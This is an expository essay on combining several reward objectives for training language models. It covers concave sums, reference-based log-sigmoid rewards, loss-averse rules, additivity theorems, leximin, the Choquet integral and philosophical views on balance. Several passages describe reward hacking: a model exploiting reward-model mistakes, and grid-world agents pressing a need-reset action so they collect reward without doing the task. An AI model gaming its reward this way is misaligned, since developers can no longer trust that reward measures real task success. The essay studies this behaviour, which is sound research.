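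When all scores are positive, multiplying them ranks sure outcomes the same way as adding their logarithms. This is because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and taking a logarithm never changes which of two positive numbers is larger. For example, (4,4) ranks above (9,1) under both rules, with products of 16 and 9 and sums of natural logarithms of 2.77 and 2.20. The product's ranking is therefore additive, although people often call the product a non-additive rule because it multiplies the scores. The two rules can still disagree about uncertain outcomes, since averaging products differs from averaging logarithms.

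One flaw of the product is that it gives 0 to both the cold plan at (10,0) and a useless reply at (0,0), although only the plan would help the user.

### Balanced in what units?

A concave rule's results also depend on the scale the developers chose for each score. They could score warmth from 0 to 100 instead, or add 10 to both scores so that each runs from 10 to 20, without changing the replies. Each cell below gives the results for three replies that originally scored (9,1), (4,4) and (1,9), in that order.

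| Rule | Original scores | Warmth × 10 | 10 added to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 10, 8, 10 | 19, 44, 91 | 30, 28, 30 |
| Sum of square roots | 4, 4, 4 | 6.16, 8.32, 10.49 | 7.68, 7.48, 7.68 |
| Product | 9, 16, 9 | 90, 160, 90 | 209, 196, 209 |
| Lower score | 1, 4, 1 | 9, 4, 1 | 11, 14, 11 |

Stretching the warmth scale by a factor of 10 doesn't change the product's ranking, because it adds the same constant to the logarithm of every reply's warmth score. With square roots, the stretch multiplies the warmth term by about 3.16, which is the same as giving warmth more weight, and the warm but unhelpful reply moves into first place. The developer can undo this by lowering the weight on warmth. Under the lower-score rule, the stretch puts the colder plan first instead, because help is usually the lower score once warmth scores are large.

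Moving the zero point is a bigger problem for the product. Adding 10 to both scores of each reply drops (4,4) from first place to last, because the logarithm's curve is nearly straight at these higher values and the rule behaves much like a plain sum. The square-root rule, which had ranked all three replies equally, then also puts (4,4) last for the same reason.

Both rules are still concave after these changes, so they still favour mixtures. But the units affect how much of the total each rule trades for balance and which replies count as balanced. A developer who wants to use logarithms therefore needs a score with a meaningful zero, such as no correct answers out of ten.

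### Measuring from a reference response

Learned rewards usually have no meaningful zero. Developers train a reward model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a person has picked the better one. Under the standard Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person prefers one response depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt would not change how well the model fits the data.

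Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, get round this by measuring each reward r from the reward of a reference response, r_ref. They then add up

log σ(r − r_ref), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ),

over the objectives. The function σ, called the sigmoid, turns the difference into the probability that people prefer the response to the reference. If judgements on different objectives are independent for any given response, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the response beats the reference on all of them.

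One example in the paper compares two responses to the same prompt. The first has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two objectives. The second has a 45% chance on one and a 99% chance on the other. Their raw rewards have the same sum, so training on that sum would raise both responses' probabilities by the same factor. The chance of succeeding on both objectives is 81% for the first response and about 45% for the second. With a KL penalty of strength 1, training on the sum of the transformed rewards would therefore raise the first response's probability by a factor about 1.8 times as large as the second's.

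The transformation is nearly a straight line well below the reference and nearly flat well above it, so raising an objective's reference makes training work on that objective for longer. Wang and colleagues use the references in place of weights. When training for harmlessness alone, they used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference. When training for helpfulness alone, they used an estimate of the reward that 85% of the starting model's responses fall below, based on 64 responses per prompt.

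They then trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be helpful and harmless, and also tried picking the best of up to 191 responses from the starting model. They counted a response as a win if it beat the starting model's median score on both objectives. The transformed sum produced more wins than the best of nine weighted sums, and its responses more often had similar scores on the two objectives.

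That test favours a rule designed to succeed on both objectives at once, so the wins are partly to be expected. The transformation also discourages reward hacking, in which a model exploits mistakes in the reward model. Wang and colleagues argue that balance explains most of the gain when the model stays close to its starting point, where there is little hacking to prevent. In a separate test on helpfulness alone, replacing the references with zero for every prompt gave worse results than the untransformed reward, which supports the worry about arbitrary zeros.

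### Squared distance from a target

Another way to fix the scale is Pihlakas's penalty, the squared distance of each score from its target. If both targets are 10, the cold plan misses one of them by 10 and gets a penalty of 100. The (5,5) reply gets 25 + 25 = 50, and the (4,4) reply gets 36 + 36 = 72, so both balanced replies beat both extremes. Raising warmth from 0 to 1 reduces the penalty by 19, while raising it from 9 to 10 reduces it by only 1.

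Moving a scale's zero makes no difference as long as the target moves with it. Stretching a scale by 10 multiplies that objective's penalty by 100, which the developer can correct with a weight. Choosing the target is harder. If the developer set both targets at 100, the penalties would be 18,100 for the cold plan, 18,050 for (5,5) and 18,432 for (4,4). The (4,4) reply would come last because all the replies would be so far from the target that a point gained on either objective would reduce the penalty by almost the same amount. This method also penalises overshooting the target, which is unsuitable for an objective where more is always better.

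### A rule that treats losses and gains differently

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, wanted a rule that guards against bad results on any objective without losing interest in good ones. Their main proposal, split-function exp-log loss aversion (SFELLA), transforms each score x and adds the results:

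f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above zero, and f(x) = 1 − e⁻ˣ otherwise.

The two halves meet smoothly at zero, and the whole function is concave. A gain of 1 adds 0.69 to the total and a loss of 1 subtracts 1.72, so offsetting that loss takes a gain of about 4.6 on another objective. A loss of 3 subtracts 19.1, and offsetting it on one other objective would take a gain of nearly 200 million.

They tested the rule on four simple grid worlds. In two of them, an agent delivers bottles and may drop one on the way if it carries two at once. A dropped bottle can't be recovered in the breakable version, but the agent can go back for it in the unbreakable version. In Sokoban, the agent has to move a box out of its way, and the shortest route pushes the box into a corner where it gets stuck. In the last, the agent can save time by leaving doors open behind it.

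The agents received one reward for doing the task and another, the alignment reward, for avoiding side effects. The researchers judged the agents by a separate score that combined the two. They compared SFELLA with three other concave rules and with an existing threshold method, which raises the alignment reward to a set level before pursuing the task. They also repeated each test with one of the rewards multiplied by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100. Each cell of the table gives average scores over 5,000 training episodes, first for SFELLA and then for the threshold method.

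| Task | Original rewards | Task reward × 100 | Alignment reward × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 5.57, 2.55 | 5.38, 2.04 | −4.33, −0.21 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 27.44, 26.40 | 27.11, 27.41 | 16.39, 17.02 |
| Sokoban | 11.06, 10.91 | 10.86, 9.90 | 2.97, 10.67 |
| Doors | 4.31, 4.51 | 4.94, 4.01 | 2.98, 2.06 |

With the original rewards, SFELLA did clearly better than the threshold method only on the breakable bottles task. Even there, the advantage was that it made fewer mistakes while learning, since the best new rule and the threshold method performed almost equally well after training.

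Changing the scale of the rewards affected SFELLA in ways that fit its formula. Its scores hardly changed when the task reward grew a hundredfold, probably because the logarithm compresses large gains. They fell on all four tasks when the alignment reward grew by as much, which is consistent with the exponential magnifying losses. A rule that also used the exponential for gains did very badly with the larger task reward, and its score on breakable bottles fell from 4.61 to −16.27. The transformed value cannot exceed 1, so the rule barely distinguishes a good result from an excellent one.

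These tests measure safe behaviour more than balance. The same researchers later ran a more direct test, in which an agent had to keep up its supplies of food and drink. An agent using a plain sum settled on one of them to avoid the penalty for moving, while agents using SFELLA or the purely exponential rule alternated between the two. When the researchers added gold and raised its value, the SFELLA agent collected several times as much gold as the exponential agent, but slightly less food and drink.

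### When every action costs something

A rule that penalises losses heavily can leave an agent unable to act. Smith and colleagues point out that with enough objectives, every action may do badly on at least one. An agent that considers only its worst objective would then always prefer to do nothing.

Concave sums are less prone to this, but they don't avoid it. Suppose an action gains 3 points on each of nine objectives and loses 3 on a tenth. The plain sum is +24. Under SFELLA, the gains total 12.5 and the loss counts as −19.1, so the action scores lower than doing nothing. If the loss were 2 points instead of 3, the action would score higher than doing nothing.

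Smith and colleagues suggest that the agent ask a human for help when the concave rule blocks an action that the plain sum would choose and no other usable plan is left. The agent can check this easily by calculating both totals. But somebody has to be available to answer, and with dozens of objectives the agent might have to ask very often.

### Rewards that an agent can satisfy without doing the task

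Supporters of target-based rewards argue that they are safer because an agent that has reached its targets has nothing more to gain. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether this limit protects a reward from exploitation. Agents in a grid world were rewarded for finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. They also had three needs (to explore, to pick things up and to open doors), each starting at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. At each step, they earned an additional reward equal to the reduction in the sum of the squared needs. This is a squared-distance rule with all its targets at zero. Since the sum starts at 0.75, no agent could earn more than 0.75 from it in an episode.

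Metoyer then gave the agents an extra action that reset all three needs to zero. Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without this action, but in only 2 with it. On a second task, the number fell from 20 out of 20 to none. In one comparison on the first task, agents succeeded in 11 of 20 runs with the goal reward alone, but in only 1 of 20 when they also received a reward based on needs they could reset.

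The reward did not favour giving up on the task. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task and found that an agent could earn more than 0.75 on every layout by reaching the goal. The best strategy found pressed the reset once or twice and still reached the goal. PPO, the standard learning algorithm used in the tests, failed to learn this strategy, and the agents kept acting almost at random. On the first task, a penalty of 0.1 per press restored success in every run, while a penalty of 0.01 left it at 3 runs out of 20.

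So the experiment is evidence about training, not about what a concave rule can rank. The agents also had an unusually easy way to cheat, but the experiment is still a good reason not to assume that a reward is safe just because it is limited.

### Reaching balance through a series of weighted sums

Training a model directly on a concave rule can take a lot of compute, because the developer has to retrain it whenever the rule changes. Xiong and Singh show how to optimise for such a rule using weighted sums, which are easier to train on. Their method applies the rule to a policy's average scores, so a policy that alternates between lopsided replies can count as balanced.

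They first choose a level that the aggregate should reach and consider the set of all score vectors that reach it. Because the rule favours mixtures, this set is convex, and any point outside it has a single nearest point inside. Each round then has three steps:

1. Find the point in the set nearest to the current average scores.
2. Use the direction from the current average to that point as the weights, and find the policy with the highest weighted sum.
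3. Average the new policy with the earlier ones, and start again.

Suppose the rule takes the lower of the two average scores, the required level is 5, and the first policy always sends the cold plan, at (10,0). The nearest point that meets the requirement is (10,5). That point has more warmth and the same help, so the next weighted sum puts all its weight on warmth and selects the empty sympathy, at (0,10). Averaging the two policies gives (5,5), which meets the requirement. The preference for balance comes from how the weights are chosen each round, since neither weighted sum expresses it.

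Xiong and Singh trained separate versions of the language model Llama 2 to be harmless, helpful and funny. They could then combine these versions for any set of weights without further training, by raising the probability that each version gives a response to the power of its weight, multiplying the results and rescaling. This works for weighted sums because the exponential in the KL formula splits into one factor per objective. They ran seven rounds and averaged these weights instead of the policies, so a single weighted sum could have produced the final model if someone had known the right weights in advance.

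With the square-root rule and equal weights on harmlessness and helpfulness, the model's average scores ended up 0.015 from the required set. Two methods that kept the weights fixed ended up 0.078 and 0.103 away. For harmlessness and humour, the square-root rule gave almost no gain, with a distance of 0.720 compared with 0.723 for the better fixed-weight method.

Training directly on the square-root reward did much worse, ending 1.314 away in the first case and 1.970 in the second. Power means generally need scores of zero or more, so Xiong and Singh had to replace negative rewards with zero. They suspect this left the model without a training signal on the responses that most needed improving. If they are right, this is a practical drawback of using rewards without a natural zero.

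They also tried the lower-score rule and report better results than an existing method that trains on the worst objective. Their figures support this only for harmlessness and helpfulness, where their lower score was 0.034 and the existing method's was −0.135. For harmlessness and humour, their lower score was 1.097 and the existing method's was 1.146.

A developer still has to decide how much balance to ask for. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, describe two ways to make that decision easier. The developer can estimate the aggregation rule from decisions people have already made. Alternatively, the developer can prepare a small portfolio of policies that includes a nearly optimal one for each of a wide range of rules, so that people can compare actual policies before committing to a value of p.

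## When the worth of one score depends on the others

The concave sums described so far value each score on its own. Raising a reply's warmth from 4 to 7 adds the same amount to the total whatever its other scores are. But some people who like balance might welcome extra warmth in a reply that is already uneven and object to it in a reply whose scores all match. No additive rule can rank replies that way, and there is an exact test for which rankings additive rules can't produce.

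The test is the independence condition. A ranking meets it if, whenever two replies have the same score on an objective, changing that score by the same amount in both never changes which reply ranks higher. When two replies share several scores, we can change them one at a time, so the condition covers every subset of the objectives. Additive rules always meet it, because a shared score adds the same term to both totals and the terms cancel.

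### A ranking that breaks the condition

Suppose the developers add brevity as a third objective and rate each reply by the sum of its three scores minus half the gap between the highest and lowest.

| Help, warmth, brevity | Total | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5,5,5) | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| (4,7,5) | 16 | 3 | 14.5 |
| (5,5,10) | 20 | 5 | 17.5 |
| (4,7,10) | 21 | 6 | 18 |

When both replies score 5 for brevity, the one with equal help and warmth comes first. When both score 10, it comes second. An additive rule with transformations f, g and h would have to satisfy

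f(5) + g(5) + h(5) > f(4) + g(7) + h(5)

f(4) + g(7) + h(10) > f(5) + g(5) + h(10).

After the brevity terms cancel, f(5) + g(5) has to be both larger and smaller than f(4) + g(7), which is impossible for any functions f and g, however steeply they curve.

The reversal happens because the same change widens the gap by a different amount in each reply. Going from (5,5) to (4,7) on help and warmth always adds one point to the total. In the less brief reply it also widens the gap from 0 to 3, which subtracts 1.5 points, while in the very brief reply the gap grows only from 5 to 6, which subtracts half a point. This arithmetic doesn't settle whether it is reasonable to rank replies this way.

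### Debreu's theorem

Independence is nearly all that separates additive rankings from the rest. Debreu (1983), in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, a reprint of a paper from 1960, is the classic source for this result, and Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, proved a more general version. The theorem makes four assumptions:

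- At least three objectives matter, meaning that a change in any one of them can change a reply's rank.
- The ranking compares every pair of replies and is consistent, so that if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C.
- Scores can take any value in a range, with no gaps.
- The ranking is continuous, so if one reply ranks strictly above another, a small enough change to their scores won't reverse the order.

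Under these assumptions, some additive rule reproduces the ranking exactly when the independence condition holds.

We can then shift each transformation up or down and multiply them all by the same positive number, but no other change keeps the rule additive and the ranking the same. Neither change can turn a concave curve into one that bends upwards. So if a group of people rank replies additively, their ranking determines the curvature of each transformation, which a developer can discover but can't choose.

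The economist W. M. Gorman showed in 1968 that we don't need to check every subset of objectives. With three objectives that always matter, for example, we need to check only two of the three pairs. If the ranking by help and warmth doesn't depend on brevity, and the ranking by warmth and brevity doesn't depend on help, then the ranking by help and brevity doesn't depend on warmth.

### Two objectives and double cancellation

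With only two objectives, independence is too easy to satisfy. Two replies with the same warmth differ only in help, so independence holds whenever more help or more warmth always improves a reply's rank. The gap rule satisfies independence with two objectives, but it isn't additive. Here are its results for nine replies.

| | Warmth 1 | Warmth 2 | Warmth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Help 2** | 2.5 | 4 | 4.5 |
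| **Help 5** | 4 | 5.5 | 7 |
| **Help 8** | 5.5 | 7 | 8.5 |

The results rise along every row and down every column, as independence requires. Now look at the ties. The replies at (2,2) and (5,1) both get 4, and the replies at (5,3) and (8,2) both get 7. In an additive rule, these ties would mean that

f(2) + g(2) = f(5) + g(1)

f(5) + g(3) = f(8) + g(2).

If we add the equations, f(5) and g(2) appear on both sides and cancel. That leaves f(2) + g(3) = f(8) + g(1), so (2,3) and (8,1) should tie as well. But the gap rule gives them 4.5 and 5.5.

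This test is called double cancellation. In general, if (a,t) ranks at least as high as (b,s), and (b,u) at least as high as (c,t), then (a,u) must rank at least as high as (c,s). Wakker shows that for two objectives and a continuous ranking, it is enough to supplement independence with the Thomsen condition, which is the same test applied only to ties. With three or more objectives, the extra test is unnecessary because, by Debreu's theorem, a continuous ranking that meets the independence condition always passes it.

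We can also see this on a graph of help against warmth, where replies that tie under a weighted sum lie on parallel straight lines. Any other additive rule gives curves, but we can turn them into parallel straight lines by stretching and squeezing the two scales separately. For example, the product's tie curves become straight on logarithmic scales. The gap rule's tie lines have a sharp corner wherever help equals warmth, and no stretching of the two scales can straighten them all. Debreu credits the mathematician G. Thomsen with first proving when such straightening is possible.

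### Scores that move in steps

Debreu's theorem assumes that scores vary smoothly, but many scores used in training don't. A test of whether code runs has two possible results, and a human rater may have five ratings to choose from. On scales like these, a ranking of outcomes scored on three objectives can meet the independence condition and still not be additive.

Wakker gives an example in which each of three scores can be −1, 0 or 1, and a person's ranking of all 27 combinations never violates independence. When the third score is 0, the person ranks (−1,0) level with (0,−1) on the other two, and (1,−1) level with (−1,1). If the ranking followed an additive rule, adding up those ties as before would make (1,0) level with (0,1), but the person prefers (1,0). So no additive rule fits the ranking, and checking only for independence would not have revealed this.

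*Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* calls a component solvable, roughly, if we can adjust its score finely enough to turn a near-tie into a tie. It shows that independence alone can guarantee an additive rule only if at least three components are solvable. If the ranking also passes the Thomsen condition, two are enough. There are counterexamples with fewer in both cases. So if a reward has graded scores for help and warmth but pass-or-fail scores for format and correctness, independence alone would not guarantee an additive rule.

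For a finite list of replies, a developer can skip checking these conditions and look for an additive rule directly. The developer assigns an unknown value to each possible score on each objective, then writes each comparison between two replies as an inequality or equation between sums of those values. A computer can then find values that satisfy them all, or show that none exist.

### The minimum

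The simplest non-additive rule takes the lowest score:

M = min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ).

The minimum gives 5 to both (5,5,5) and (5,5,10), and 4 to both (4,7,5) and (4,7,10), so it doesn't reverse the order as the gap rule does. It still violates the independence condition, because a low shared score can create a tie. If both replies scored 1 for brevity, (5,5,1) and (4,7,1) would tie at 1. If both scored 5 for brevity instead, the first would win by 5 to 4.

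The disadvantage of using the minimum is that it ignores everything except the worst score. Bouveret and Lemaître describe this problem, known as the drowning effect, in *Finding leximin-optimal solutions using constraint programming*. For example, an option that scores 0 on everything ties with one that scores 1,000 on everything except for a single 0. Chebyshev scalarisation has the same weakness.

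One remedy is to add a small multiple of the scores' total to the lowest score, which gives min(s₁, …, sₙ) + ρ(s₁ + … + sₙ). If ρ is positive, any improvement raises the result, though improving the worst score raises it most. Kaliszewski (2024), in *On non-Pareto efficiency*, notes that versions of this rule are common in optimisation with several objectives.

### Weights that depend on rank

A rank-weighted average sorts the scores first and then attaches the weights to positions in the order. If s₍₁₎ is the lowest of three scores and s₍₃₎ the highest, the result is

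w₁s₍₁₎ + w₂s₍₂₎ + w₃s₍₃₎.

The gap rule belongs to this family, except that its weights add up to 3 instead of 1. Subtracting half the gap takes away half of the highest score and adds half of the lowest, so the weights are 1.5, 1 and 0.5, from the lowest score to the highest. For (4,7,10), that gives 6 + 7 + 5 = 18, as before. The minimum has weights of 1, 0 and 0.

The rank-weighted rule favours balance when it gives the largest weight to the lowest score and the smallest to the highest. There are six ways to assign the three weights to help, warmth and brevity, and each gives an ordinary weighted sum. Because the rule puts the most weight on the lowest score, its result is always the lowest of the six sums. If two replies tie at T, all six sums are at least T for both replies, and so for any mixture of the two. The mixture therefore can't rank below them.

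Rules based on the Gini coefficient work the same way. Economists use this coefficient to measure inequality, and it is 0 when everyone has the same amount. It doesn't measure how good the scores are, but we can combine it with the total by multiplying the total by one minus the coefficient. For three scores, this is the same as subtracting two thirds of the gap between the highest and lowest, so the weights are 5/3, 1 and 1/3, from the lowest score to the highest. This rule also reverses the order in the example, ranking (5,5,5) above (4,7,5) by 15 to 14 but (4,7,10) above (5,5,10) by 17 to about 16.7.

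These rules need scores that are comparable across objectives, since otherwise comparing a warmth score with a help score is meaningless. They also treat all objectives alike, because each weight applies to a position in the order of scores rather than to a particular objective. A developer who thinks help matters more than brevity can't express that through these weights.

Another limitation is that the rule behaves like a plain weighted sum as long as the objectives' ranking by score stays the same. Under the gap rule, (2,4,10), (2,5,8) and every mixture of them get 12, although (2,5,8) is more even than (2,4,10).

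### Penalising imbalance too much

The gap rule subtracts half the gap, but a developer could subtract more. If the penalty is c times the gap, the weights on the lowest, middle and highest scores become 1 + c, 1 and 1 − c. At c = 1, the highest score no longer counts. Above that, it counts against the reply, so a model trained on this reward could get a higher reward by lowering its best score. With c = 2, for example, (5,5,5) gets 15 and (5,5,10) gets only 10, although the second reply is equally helpful and warm and much more concise.

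Kaliszewski deliberately explores rules like this by making ρ negative in the formula that adds a multiple of the total to the minimum. He applies them to the Human Development Index, which takes the geometric mean of scores for life expectancy, education and income. In the 2022 data, Denmark ranks 6th and the United Kingdom 18th. With ρ at −0.2, the United Kingdom rises to 3rd and Denmark to 5th. But Denmark scores higher on all three measures, and the United Kingdom overtakes it only because its own scores are closer together.

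Kaliszewski argues that it is legitimate to value evenness this much because every way of reducing several scores to one number is subjective. That may be acceptable for describing how evenly a country has developed. It is much harder to accept in a reward, because it means giving a higher reward to a reply that is worse in every respect.

### The Choquet integral

The Choquet integral, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet, lets a developer say which objectives need to go together. Instead of a weight for each objective, it uses a value v for each group of objectives. The value of all of them together is 1, and adding an objective to a group never lowers its value. For three objectives the formula is

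s₍₁₎ + (s₍₂₎ − s₍₁₎) · v(the top two) + (s₍₃₎ − s₍₂₎) · v(the top one).

Every objective reaches at least the lowest score, so the amount up to that score counts in full. The increase from there to the next-lowest score is multiplied by the weight given to the group of objectives that reach it, and so on up to the highest score.

Suppose help alone is worth 0.3, warmth alone is worth 0.1, and both together are worth 1. The cold plan at (10,0) gets 10 × 0.3 = 3, the empty sympathy at (0,10) gets 1, and the balanced replies at (5,5) and (4,4) get 5 and 4. The balanced replies score higher because help and warmth together are worth more than the sum of their separate values. These values also make help count for more than warmth, which a rank-weighted average can't do.

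The rule becomes more useful when some objectives overlap. Imagine that the developers score help, warmth and politeness, and think that warmth and politeness largely do the same job. They might choose these values:

| Group of objectives | Value |
|---|---|
| Help alone | 0.3 |
| Warmth alone, or politeness alone | 0.2 |
| Warmth and politeness | 0.25 |
| Help and warmth, or help and politeness | 0.9 |
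| All three | 1 |

A warm, polite but unhelpful reply at (2,8,8) gets 2 + 6 × 0.25 = 3.5. A helpful, warm but impolite reply at (8,8,2) gets 2 + 6 × 0.9 = 7.4. Any rank-weighted average would score them equally, because both have one 2 and two 8s. The Choquet integral can reward balance between help and warmth without also rewarding it between warmth and politeness.

The other rules are special cases of the Choquet integral. If each group is worth the sum of its members' values, the integral is a weighted sum. If a group's value depends only on its size, the integral is a rank-weighted average. For example, when the gap rule is divided by 3 so that its weights add up to 1, any pair of objectives is worth one half and any single objective is worth one sixth. If every group except the full set is worth nothing, the integral is the minimum.

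The drawback of this flexibility is the number of values to choose. Three objectives need six values besides the fixed ones, and ten objectives need 1,022. The scores also have to be comparable, as with the rank-weighted rules.

### Both or nothing

Some rewards give credit only when every objective reaches a pass mark:

R = 1 if every score is at or above its pass mark, and R = 0 otherwise.

The multilingual reward in *LANG* works this way. With pass marks of 4 for both help and warmth, the balanced replies at (5,5) and (4,4) get 1 and the two extremes get 0. This rule is even cruder than the minimum, because it scores (4,4) the same as (10,10), and a near miss at (3,10) the same as a useless reply at (0,0).

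An additive rule can come quite close to the both-or-nothing rule. If the developers count how many of the two objectives a reply passes, a reply that passes both gets 2 and every other reply gets 0 or 1. Counting therefore never reverses a strict preference of the both-or-nothing rule. The only difference is that counting ranks a reply that passes one objective above a reply that passes neither, while the both-or-nothing rule ties them. No additive rule can avoid giving this partial credit, and experiments would be needed to show how much that matters in training.

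### Leximin

Like the minimum, leximin compares two options by their lowest scores. If those are equal, it compares the second lowest, then the third lowest, and so on, which avoids the drowning effect.

Bouveret and Lemaître illustrate it with three objects shared among three people, one each. The table lists how much each person values what they get in each of the six possible allocations.

| Allocation | Values | From lowest to highest |
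|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 9, 1 | 1, 3, 9 |
| 2 | 3, 8, 7 | 3, 7, 8 |
| 3 | 5, 3, 1 | 1, 3, 5 |
| 4 | 5, 8, 3 | 3, 5, 8 |
| 5 | 7, 3, 7 | 3, 7, 7 |
| 6 | 7, 9, 3 | 3, 7, 9 |

The minimum rules out allocations 1 and 3 and ties the other four. Leximin then drops allocation 4, because its second-lowest value is only 5, and picks allocation 6 for its highest value of 9. (The plain sum also picks allocation 6 here, so the example shows how leximin breaks ties, not that it disagrees with adding.)

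Leximin meets the independence condition, though it may seem non-additive because it starts with the worst score. We can also apply leximin by finding the lowest score that the two options don't have equally often and choosing the option that has it less often. A shared score adds one to both counts, so it can't affect the choice.

Leximin is not continuous. It ranks a reply scoring (5.001, 5.001) above one scoring (5, 10), and would still do so if the extra 0.001 were only a millionth. But with no extra at all, the reply scores (5, 5) and ranks below (5, 10).

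When scores are continuous, no rule that gives each reply a single number can reproduce leximin, even if the rule isn't additive. Suppose some function F did. For every number a between 0 and 10, the reply (a,10) ranks above (a,a), so there is an interval between F(a,a) and F(a,10). If b is greater than a, then (b,b) ranks above (a,10), so the interval for b lies entirely above the interval for a. Since the intervals don't overlap, each must contain a different fraction. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 10 than there are fractions, so F can't exist.

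The difficulty disappears when scores move in steps. For n objectives with whole-number scores, Bouveret and Lemaître give the formula

−(n^(−s₁) + n^(−s₂) + … + n^(−sₙ)).

We can read each term as a penalty. With three objectives, a score of 0 has a penalty of 1, and each additional point divides the penalty by three. Three scores of 5 therefore have the same total penalty as a single score of 4. Any reply that contains a 4 has a larger total penalty than (5,5,5), even if its other two scores are 10. The same reasoning applies at every level of the scale. When two replies have the same lowest score, those penalties cancel and the comparison depends on the next lowest scores.

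This formula is an ordinary additive rule with a concave transformation. Bouveret and Lemaître present it for finite sets of options, but with whole-number scores it also works when the scale has no upper limit. Leximin differs from ranking by the minimum only by breaking ties, so whenever two options have different worst scores, the formula ranks the one with the higher worst score first. An additive rule can therefore give the worst score absolute priority when the scale has discrete steps.

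Their other formula is −(s₁^(−q) + … + sₙ^(−q)), where q is large enough and all scores are above zero. It gives the same ranking as the power mean with p = −q. For two whole-number scores from 1 to 10, q = 3 is too small, because it ranks (5,10) above (6,6). With q = 4, the ranking matches leximin's for every pair of replies. So even a moderately negative p can rule out accepting a lower worst score in exchange for a higher best one.

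The formulas become impractical with more objectives and longer scales. Suppose there are ten objectives scored from 0 to 10. Under the first formula, raising a score from 0 to 1 is worth 0.9, while raising one from 9 to 10 is worth 0.0000000009, a billion times less. Single-precision arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits, would round away the second improvement whenever another score was 0. Bouveret and Lemaître therefore prefer to work in stages. They maximize the lowest score, then hold it fixed while they maximize the second-lowest, and so on up to the highest.

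### Checking rules against axioms

Another way to choose a rule is to list the properties it should have and see which rules have them. Zhao, Xu and Luo (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization*, do this for problems in which several parties, each with their own objectives, must agree on a shared set of solutions. The usual way to grade the sets that different algorithms find is to average how well a set serves each party. In one of their examples, a set that falls short by 0.73 for each party gets almost the same average as one that falls short by 0.14 for one party and 1.36 for the other.

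They propose four axioms:

- **Pareto monotonicity:** if a change helps at least one party and harms none, the grade goes up.
- **Symmetry:** swapping the parties around makes no difference.
- **Balance preference:** if two sets have the same total benefit and one spreads it more evenly, that one gets the higher grade.
- **Acceptability:** replacing a solution that all parties can accept with one that some party can't lowers the grade.

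Their supplement compares five rules.

| Rule | Pareto monotonicity | Symmetry | Balance preference | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Minimum | No | Yes | No | No |
| Jain's index, or 1 − Gini | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nash product | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nash product with a penalty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The minimum fails on Pareto monotonicity because helping a party who isn't the worst off may not raise it. It also fails on balance, because going from (1,5,9) to (1,6,8) makes the benefits more even but leaves the lowest at 1. Jain's index, like the Gini coefficient, measures only evenness. It equals the square of the total benefit, divided by the product of the number of parties and the sum of the squared benefits. If one party's benefit rises from 1 to 2 while the other's stays at 1, Jain's index falls from 1 to 0.9, although nobody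 is worse off.

The Nash product multiplies the parties' benefits and has the first three properties as long as every benefit is positive. It doesn't account for which solutions a party would refuse, so Zhao and colleagues subtract a penalty for solutions that require too large a concession. They prove that the penalised product has all four properties if the penalty is heavy enough.

Different algorithms won under the penalised product and the average on 16 of the 22 benchmark problems without a tie. The penalty also contributes to those differences, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying.

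Zhao and colleagues also say that the balance axiom is incompatible with "purely additive or mean-based aggregation schemes". That is true of the arithmetic mean but not of additive rules in general. They prove that the Nash product favours balance by treating it as a sum of logarithms, and the sum of square roots also has the first three properties.

They measure each party's benefit as a constant C minus that party's loss, and also mistakenly say that C doesn't affect how solution sets compare. Changing C moves the zero point, which can reverse the product's ranking, as adding 10 to every score did earlier. A set with losses of 5 and 5 ranks above one with losses of 1 and 8 when C is 10, but below it when C is 100. In their experiments, they set C just above the largest observed loss, which makes the product sensitive to imbalance, but setting C there is a choice about how much balance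 to ask for.

The axioms also allow both additive and non-additive rules. The gap rule, with its weights of 1.5, 1 and 0.5, has the same three properties as the Nash product, and Zhao and colleagues don't claim that the product is the only rule that fits. If the independence condition were added to those three properties, then by Debreu's theorem, for three or more parties and a continuous ranking, the only rules left would apply one strictly concave, rising function to every party's benefit and add up the results.

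## Whether balance among values is a good of its own

The gap rule and the sum of square roots both rank a reply scoring 5 for help and 5 for warmth above the cold plan at (10,0), but for what seem to be different reasons. The gap rule subtracts half the difference between the highest and lowest scores, so it seems to treat unevenness itself as a fault. The sum of square roots never compares one score with another, and favours the even reply only because an extra point raises the sum more when added to a low score than to a high one. Philosophers have argued for over a century about which kind of reason is sound, mostly in relation to lives and societies. A developer who accepts the second kind has grounds to accept the independence condition, which the gap rule violates.

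### Wholes and their parts

G. E. Moore warned in 1903 that we must not assume a whole is worth the same as the sum of its parts, and he called the exceptions organic unities. *Organic Unities* (Heathwood, 2013) raises this warning against the simplest way to judge a life, which is to add up how good its days were. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown, 2020) gives some everyday examples. A football team of mediocre players who coordinate well may beat a team of brilliant individualists, and a knife and fork are very useful together but much less so alone.

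Moore thought that the parts keep their own values and the whole adds or removes some value of its own. Others, including Christine Korsgaard, hold that the parts change in value when they come together. We can describe the gap rule either way. If we write it as the total minus half the gap, every point counts as 1 and the whole reply is penalized for being uneven. If we write it with weights of 1.5, 1 and 0.5, from the lowest score to the highest, there is no separate penalty, but the value of a point depends on how the other scores compare. Both versions give the same results, so we can't tell from the formula alone whether someone who uses it considers balance a good.

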